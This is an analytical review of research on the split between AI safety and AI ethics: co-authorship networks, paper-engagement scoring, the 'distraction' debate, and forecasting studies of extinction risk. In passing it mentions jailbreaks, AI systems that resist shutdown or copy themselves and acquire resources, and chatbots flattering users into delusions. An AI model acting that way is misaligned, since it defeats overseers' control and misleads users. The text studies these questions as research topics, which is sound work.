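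Most of these papers had nothing to do with safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller filtered them twice. They first searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "AI arms race", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, this search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also let in many irrelevant ones. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts of the remaining 11,831 papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked a sample of 120 of these screening decisions and closely agreed with them.

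Roytburg and Miller then labelled each paper by its keywords. A paper that matched only safety terms was "pure safety", one that matched only ethics terms was "pure ethics", and the 9.5% that matched both were "mixed". They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They also drew a network that linked any two authors who had written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors.

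Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same group. In a network with ten links, for example, five might join two safety researchers, three might join two ethicists, and two might join a safety researcher to an ethicist. Eight of the ten links stay inside a field, so homophily is 80%. Homophily can also be calculated for each field separately. Five of the seven links involving a safety researcher stay inside safety (71%), and three of the five involving an ethicist stay inside ethics (60%). Both figures are below 80% because each cross-field link counts against both fields.

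In the real network, homophily, the share of links that join two authors in the same field, was 83.1%. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethicists was 68.2%. These figures imply that only about half of all links would have stayed within a field if authors had paired up without regard to it. Roytburg and Miller compared the network with two null models, which show what chance alone would produce. One kept the links and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The other kept each author's number of links but randomized whom the author was linked to. They ran each model 1,000 times and found that the real network was clearly more divided than chance would explain.

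### The authors who do both

Of the 4,564 authors, 27% had published only on safety, 22% only on ethics and 51% on both. This makes the 83.1% harder to interpret, because it is unclear how more than four in five collaborations could stay inside one field when half the authors work in both. Roytburg and Miller describe the collaborations as being between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but they don't explain how they treated the mixed authors.

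For every link between the fields, the published 73.5% implies 2.774 links inside safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265), and the 68.2% implies 2.145 links inside ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318). Internal links therefore make up 4.919 of every 5.919 links, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure. So the calculation includes only two groups and no mixed group.

Roytburg and Miller can't have dropped the mixed authors, who have published on both subjects, either. That would leave only authors whose papers never match the other field's terms. No safety author could then have written a paper with an ethics author, and the network's homophily would be 100%. Most likely, Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the side where most of that author's keywords fell. If so, many of the collaborations they call exclusive involve a mixed author.

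How researchers who publish in both fields are classified can change the result a lot. Suppose one of the safety researchers in the ten-link network has also published on bias, and two of the five links within safety are hers. Counting her as a third kind of researcher lowers homophily from 80% to 60%, even though the collaborations are the same.

"Mixed" is a loose label, though, because it includes someone with ten papers on jailbreaks (tricks that get an AI system to ignore its safeguards) and one that mentions misinformation. The 51% figure is therefore too high as a measure of how many people really work in both fields, while the word "exclusively" makes that number seem too low.

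### How fragile are the links?

Most of the connections do run through a small number of authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethicists. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. (The paper's abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.) However, the top 5% had a rather similar share in the scrambled networks, at 86.4% with random labels and 77% with random links, because in any network where a few people write with dozens of others, most chains will run through them.

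The links between the fields depend on a few people, but there is little sign that they are unusually fragile. Roytburg and Miller call the connection extremely fragile because the share of chains that ran through the top 1% fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but it also fell to zero in both scrambled networks. With 200 authors removed, the top 5% still carried 50.8% of the chains in the real network, compared with 47.5% and 18.3% in the scrambled ones.

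Another of their results does not fit well with the idea of two closed camps. Co-authorship linked 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethicist within five steps, clearly below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But it linked only 15% of pairs of ethicists, so a typical ethicist was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethicist. Safety researchers were more close-knit, with 23.6% of pairs linked, while the ethicists look more like scattered small groups.

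The most important limit of Roytburg and Miller's study is that it doesn't compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields. The study finds that safety and ethics researchers mix less than chance would predict, but the same is presumably true of researchers in machine translation and robotics. Without that comparison, the 83.1% figure could reflect a schism or ordinary specialisation.

The groups in the network also don't quite match the factions in the public debate. The safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "AI robustness" and "explainability", and many people work on those topics without expecting AI to kill people. The network leaves out preprints and forum posts, where people who do expect this publish much of their work.

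### How often do researchers discuss the other field?

Co-authorship is a strict test of whether two fields are connected, since researchers can read and argue with each other's work without writing papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) instead examined the contents of 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 came from the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, going back to 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conferences of its own, so the other 1,780 came from an earlier collection and from 35 safety labs and individual researchers, and included preprints.

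Each paper got two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measured how seriously the paper discusses the other field's positions, from never mentioning them to making them the central topic. Integration measured how far the paper combines the concerns of both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, which gives four combinations of high and low scores, or "modes".

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
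|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | about 96% | about 95% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, and 163 fell into the other three modes. (Another 19 had no full text online.) A coexisting paper covers the other field's topics alongside its own without discussing that field's views on them. A bridging paper might use a safety technique to address an ethical question, such as whose values a system should learn. A confrontational paper rejects the other field's framing, for example by arguing that people who fear loss of control assume a competence that real systems often lack.

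Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, though only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers were. Safety papers mentioned the other field more often, but 60% of them never mentioned AI ethics, and 75% of ethics papers never mentioned AI safety. Most mentions in both fields were in passing.

GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, gave the scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 of the papers themselves, all 172 that the model had put in one of the rarer modes and 100 of the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. It was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The paper stresses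 these later figures, but they aren't independent, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had seen the model's arguments by then.

The checks also left out more than 3,000 papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If 2% of those were actually bridging papers, the total number of bridging papers would more than double. The 95.4% figure would barely change, so the main finding is fairly secure, but the small differences between the rarer modes are less certain.

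Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring doesn't justify such a harsh word. A paper on bias in loan decisions gets the label just for not mentioning superintelligence, even though that omission may not be a refusal. Such silence is more surprising when both fields are working on the same problem, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven risks that both fields work on.

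| Shared problem | What ethics researchers tend to ask | What safety researchers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems | Can people understand and contest a decision about them? | What is happening inside the model, and can developers monitor and control it? |
| Badly specified systems | Where do people and AI misunderstand each other? | How should the system work, and does it? |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Are the outcomes fair? | Does the test detect failures and dangerous abilities? |
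| Weak governance | Who is liable? | Is the system robust throughout its life? |
| Obscure training data | Did the company have a right to use the data? | What has the model memorised? |
| Conditions that change after training | Does the system stay fair? | Does it keep working? |
| Malicious use | Will it obey an unethical command? | Can someone break its safeguards? |

The fields share some remedies too, especially methods for finding out what people value and getting AI systems to act on it. Other topics appear almost entirely in one field. Only ethics papers covered facial recognition or letting affected people help design a system. Safety papers accounted for nearly all the work on self-improving AI systems and on outsiders tampering with the reward signals a system learns from.

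### The distraction argument

Despite this overlap, some ethicists see AI safety as an obstacle, often because they think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Attention, money and talent are limited, so whatever goes to a speculative catastrophe can't go to people AI is hurting now. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice". In 2023 the editors of *Nature* took this view and told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic worries must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That paper argues that neither side pays enough attention to how AI affects poorer countries.

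Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the argument into numbered premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves
- it lets companies direct discussion towards the future
- it leads politicians to legislate for future AI

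The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of extinction. Executives have always been prominent in policy debates, and tobacco and energy companies used their prominence to play down risks. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did when it took its image generator offline for producing historically inaccurate pictures. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks.

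This shows that the argument's causal claims lack evidence, but they could still be true. California passed laws on deepfakes, but it might have passed more if SB 1047 had not taken up so much of the year. Swoboda and colleagues admit that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased text out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They also accept that the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety emphasised existential risk, though they consider this natural for an international meeting. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

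The best direct test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, they rated how likely the harms were and how much they would matter, and in the third they rated all three.

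The doomsday items made people more worried about existential harm, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause immediate harms.

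In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). It would have been decent evidence of distraction if the larger third experiment had replicated it, but that experiment found a small, insignificant change in the opposite direction.

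So the argument is probably wrong about what ordinary readers worry about, at least just after they have read a few headlines. The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of years of coverage. They also don't cover a foundation with one grant to give or a minister with time for one bill, who must choose between concerns that a survey respondent can rate equally high. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions, and treats the question of funding and regulatory attention as open. There is less evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues report that search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew and that funders kept paying for it, but nobody knows how much either would have grown otherwise.

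The study has been cited for more than it showed. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, took it to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post also complained that Hoes had called existential worries "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the weaker claim that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

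Campaigners may also have a tactical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI, whereas warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure. They work for advocacy and policy groups that want such pressure, so the paper is advice to allies as much as research.

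### Advice that engineers can use

People on the safety side, for their part, complain that recommendations based on words like "justice" can be hard to put into practice. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. An ethicist may be right that a hiring system should be just and inclusive, but no setting in a model corresponds to justice, so the engineer who has to change the code can't do much with this advice.

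Ethicists can reply that they invented some of the field's most practical tools. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list bias audits, datasheets and model cards among them. An engineer can fill in a datasheet or a model card in an afternoon. A datasheet records where training data came from and what it is suitable for. A model card records similar information about a finished model, including how well it works for different groups of people.

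Many ethicists also write for readers who aren't engineers. A city council can understand advice not to buy facial recognition at all, for example, and no change to the software would satisfy that advice. Johnson (2026) argues more generally in *Measuring the Machine* that testing a model in isolation hides how people and institutions shape what it does.

AI safety also relies on vague terms. Bristow and colleagues point out that "alignment" leaves open whether an AI should follow people's stated preferences, their interests or their values, and how it should combine those of people who disagree. An engineer told to "align it with human values" has no clearer instructions than one told to "make it fair". Both fields have had to turn a broad moral term into something they can measure, and some of its meaning is lost in the process.

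Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data give the complaint a little support. Papers in the three rarer modes raised discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42 to 50%, against 35%), but proposed methods for making systems fairer less often (18 to 25%, against 30%). None of these differences is statistically significant by itself, and the papers come from both fields. At most, they suggest that people who write about the divide are more likely than others to name harms and less likely to propose fixes.

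### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues think it is misleading to divide the research into two camps. They argue that bias and inequality are not "short-term" problems, because they will be around for the foreseeable future, and that trouble controlling AI may not be a "long-term" one. The labels "safety" and "ethics" also overlap, since protecting future generations is an ethical concern and a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty face match is a safety problem for the person arrested.

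They also argue that people in the debate disagree about many separate questions, including whether recent progress in AI is a step change, whether anyone can measure intelligence as a quantity, whether freely available models are dangerous, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Some participants, such as security specialists and open-source developers, belong to neither camp. Not all of the pause letter signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) shared the letter's existential fears.

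A larger survey supports this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Next came the centralisation of power with 23.5%, disinformation with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6% each. The list isn't specific to either camp. The five-year limit probably favoured near-term risks, but two unified camps would still have produced more agreement.

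Bristow and colleagues worry that the stereotype could become self-fulfilling. Political scientists call it "ideological sorting" when people's opinions on separate questions start to line up with their group. Sorting leaves fewer people who agree with each side about something and can vouch for one side to the other. Bristow and colleagues want more of these "surprising validators", such as an ethicist who says that some of the excitement about AI is justified, or a safety researcher who asks colleagues to stop quoting p(doom).

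Their argument includes no measurements of its own, but it exposes a weakness in the existing ones. Roytburg and Miller placed every paper on a scale between safety and ethics, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started with one set of safety papers and one set of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work, which brings social science into safety research and is an obvious place to look for people between the two camps. Studies that begin with two categories will find two groups, so these studies can't show whether two is the right number. The camps may still be real, since people can fight under inaccurate labels.

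### Specialisation, neglect and conflict

Most of the separation between the fields looks like ordinary specialisation. Someone who tests whether a loan program treats women fairly has little reason to cite work on AI systems that resist being switched off, and vice versa. Half of the authors with more than one paper have at least touched on both subjects, which would be surprising if the fields were hostile to each other.

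The separation becomes neglect when researchers in the two fields affect each other's work without noticing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of methods that reduce toxic speech in language models but also bias the models against marginalised groups. A researcher who measures only toxicity would count such a method as a success. Robustness is another gap. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers did, although people on both sides have an interest in systems that don't break.

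Open conflict between the two fields is rare in their papers, with 32 cases in more than 3,500. This count surely understates the conflict, because peer review discourages insults and neither study looked at social media, where much of the quarrel takes place. Bristow and colleagues thought the subject so sensitive that they withheld several of their references and thanked none of their commenters by name, which is unusual for an academic paper partly about terminology.

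If specialisation explains most of the separation, merging the fields would be a mistake, and the better proposals don't call for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two communities to work on shared problems, but leave open whether they should share a worldview. For example, they suggest studying how safeguards from one field interfere with those from the other, and what happens when many individually safe AI systems interact. They found only six papers on such interactions that engaged with the other field.

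Roytburg and Miller make two more ambitious proposals: benchmarks that a model could pass only by both resisting jailbreaks and treating groups fairly, and conference events that require technical and social scientists to write together. The benchmarks are the better idea because they would reveal conflicts between the two goals. Compulsory co-authorship would lower homophily, but co-authors can still ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller place their hopes in a new body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, though they note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

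Some people don't want to bring the two fields together. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge critics who reject the idea that both sides have something to offer, but believe such critics are a minority. Other ethicists would cooperate if safety researchers admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

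## Do the factions disagree about evidence, values or worldview?

Counts of papers and co-authors show that safety researchers and ethicists mostly work apart, but not why people disagree about how dangerous AI is. To study that more directly, one team paid opponents to argue with each other for two months, and others surveyed AI experts or analyzed what people had said on a podcast.

In an ordinary dispute over evidence, each side can name something that would change its mind, and does change its mind when that happens. Two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge can carry lorries can agree on a load test and accept the result. If they disagree about values, the test won't help much, because they may both put the chance of a collapse at one in ten thousand and still disagree about whether to open the bridge. A difference in worldview is harder to define. If one engineer trusts load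 tests and the other trusts only designs that have stood for fifty years, they won't agree on what the test showed.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts on various dangers with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers thought this proved little. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months "in the middle of a dozen other questions" was too short to absorb it.

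FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what divides them and what evidence would settle it. This study had fewer participants and gave them more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, with "the potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration changed to "the limits" in the subtitle.

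The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, the large EA funder, paid for the study, and its staff recommended the first of the concerned participants. This was a reasonable response to critics who wanted better advocates for AI risk, but it meant the concerned group consisted of one community's chosen spokespeople. The sceptics were mostly careful generalists, so the study is weak evidence about AI researchers like Yann LeCun. It also didn't include accelerationists or ethicists as groups.

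Participants argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, each between one sceptic and one concerned participant. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. FRI also gave the sceptics extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and arranged for them to question experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The study was therefore a better test of whether the sceptics would change their minds than of whether the concerned participants would.

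Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

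The gap between the medians shrank by five points, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and the sceptics' arguments contributed little to this. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that, after the release of GPT-4, politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

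The debate itself changed few minds, but the three people who cited the reaction to GPT-4 changed their views in response to evidence, as people do in an ordinary factual dispute. They had thought regulation would reduce the danger, so they became less worried when regulation began to look more likely.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap: the two sides had not engaged properly with each other, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different worldviews.

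They found moderate evidence that poor engagement did not explain the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each side's account of its opponents mostly matched what those opponents had written. The concerned knew that sceptics consider it very hard to kill everyone and distrust theories without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned point to fast progress, unsolved technical problems and companies with reasons to rush. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, though three concerned participants and one sceptic were not.

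A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum noticed that the concerned group began its own list of arguments with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics left this claim out when they summarised the concerned group's position. Their own leading argument was the opposite claim, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

An estimate of extinction risk can depend heavily on whether the assumed default is survival or catastrophe. Suppose extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance. The chance of all five is about 3%. Now suppose survival requires five independent successes, each with an 80% chance. The chance of all five is about 33%, which leaves about a 67% chance of catastrophe. The results differ this much even though none of the individual probabilities is extreme, and no single observation shows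 which default is right.

### The best crux

FRI also asked participants to find cruxes, in this case events that might happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of these into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and gave four promising ones about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then worked out what they must believe if it didn't happen, using the rule that the two cases have to average out to the original forecast:

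P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, their estimate would fall to 6.2%. If it didn't, their estimate would have to rise to 29.7%, because the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to stay at 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). So a question could change someone's mind a lot and still not be expected to change it much, because the answer that would do so is unlikely.

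The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

Arithmetic explains some of the sceptics' apparent stubbornness. To be consistent, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. Even if the estimate rose tenfold, the gap between the two sides would narrow by less than one percentage point.

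The two sides also have to disagree about how likely the event is. If they agreed, each would expect its own forecast to stay the same on average, so the gap between them would normally stay the same on average too. In an invented example, a concerned person whose forecast is 25% thinks evaluators have a 60% chance of finding such an AI, and would go to 30% if they did and 17.5% if they didn't. A sceptic whose forecast is 1% puts the chance at 20%, and would go to 3% or 0.5%. The gap of 24 points would grow to 27 if evaluators found the AI and shrink to 17 if they didn't. A neutral observer who put the chance at 40% would expect a gap of 21 points, so even this good crux would close only an eighth of the gap on average.

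FRI didn't ask participants how they would react if several of the events happened together, so the 5% isn't a limit on how much events by 2030 could affect the disagreement. It does show that a single agreed test is unlikely to settle the argument.

The two groups also had mostly different cruxes, meaning questions whose answers could change their minds. The concerned cared most about whether researchers could solve alignment, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. Common subjects of public debate, such as the economic effects of AI and progress on many capabilities, were weak cruxes.

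The same result might mean different things to the two groups. Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial incident that technically meets the definition.

### The next thousand years

The groups largely agreed about how capable AI will become. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median date was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

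FRI also asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median estimate of the chance of such a disaster was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics, so the sceptics also saw a substantial risk over that period.

FRI had changed both the period and the list of disasters, so these figures don't show which change brought the groups together. Answers to another question suggest that the period matters more. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of people before 2100, a much lower threshold than extinction, the concerned gave 32% and the sceptics 1%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how fast things will happen. Participants on both sides admitted that nobody has much of a record of forecasting that far ahead.

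### Starting points

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

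Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what to make of this. One thought the concerned position might simply require longer arguments, because a sceptic can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while a concerned person has to explain why the future will be different. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. This reader added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history.

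That is a fair point, but superforecasters have a habit of assuming that little will change. They earned their reputations mostly on political questions that resolved within two years, where that assumption does well, but it may do worse over a century.

*The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, an essay by a journalist trained in philosophy, goes further than FRI. It compares the debate to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit but never both at once. The writer found Yudkowsky and Soares's book persuasive, and also the case for AI as normal technology, but could not take both seriously at the same time. To the writer, a worldview combines assumptions, evidence, ways of making predictions and values into one story, in which a faulty part is hard to notice from outside.

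The comparison works well for some evidence. Chatbots have flattered some users into delusions, and companies have struggled to stop this. Yudkowsky and Soares take it as a sign that developers can't control the AIs they grow. Someone who sees AI as normal technology can take it as a dangerous product defect of a kind that regulators and engineers have dealt with before. But the title is too strong, because Yudkowsky and Soares do make an argument, and the FRI participants could say which observations would change their views and by how much.

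### When friends change their minds

One of FRI's cruxes was whether participants' own peers would become more or less worried by 2030. Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from the answer.

Relying on peers could be sensible. If a careful colleague changes her mind about AI, she has probably seen something important, and nobody has time to check everything. It could also be conformity, since disagreeing with all your friends is unpleasant. Rosenberg and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely but admit that their data can't distinguish between the two. Either way, a person who relies on peers will change their mind more slowly if those peers all belong to one faction, even if everyone in it is honest.

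Scientists who disagree about other subjects also often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations about whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Participants rarely abandoned their original theory and tended to leave with a more refined version of it.

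### Who was right about AI progress?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
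| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters gave these four results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it came in July 2025.

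The experts' better forecasts on AI don't necessarily mean that the superforecasters underestimate the risk of extinction. On climate technology, the experts were further off because they expected faster progress than actually occurred. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts seem to have expected more change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

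Accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-term risks, including extinction. This is weak evidence in either direction, because many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of assuming nothing would change. Still, neither side can use this record to show that the better forecasters agree with it.

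The results also show little about how people responded to being wrong. In 2023, two years before the gold medal, the sceptics told FRI that capabilities were mostly weak cruxes, so a superforecaster can admit to having badly misjudged the Olympiad without becoming much more afraid of AI. The timing is evidence against an opponent's reasonable suspicion that this is an excuse.

### Tools or agents

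Another explanation is that many experts don't know the arguments for AI risk and so aren't worried about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, on how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be "tools without their own goals or drives" tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that someone could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

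These are tendencies rather than camps. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

Field found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. For example, 41% of people who didn't know much about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought we could always turn AI off. Among those who did know about it, 15% thought so.

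The data are too limited to support much of this. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Those who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, and their average scores probably come from just seven people, since all are multiples of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The correlation between knowing about "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

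The abstract also understates how much the experts knew. According to the abstract, only 21% of them had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like survival and resources. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably many more.

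Even if the correlation is real, the causation could run the other way. Someone who thinks the subject is silly has little reason to read about it, while a safety researcher learns the vocabulary at work. FRI's sceptics provide better evidence, because they spent weeks on the subject and could explain their opponents' arguments, yet hardly became more worried.

Field also tried to change people's minds by giving each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. The texts made no clear difference, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The most dramatic warning, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, did no better than the article.

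### Persuading newcomers

People without settled views may be easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

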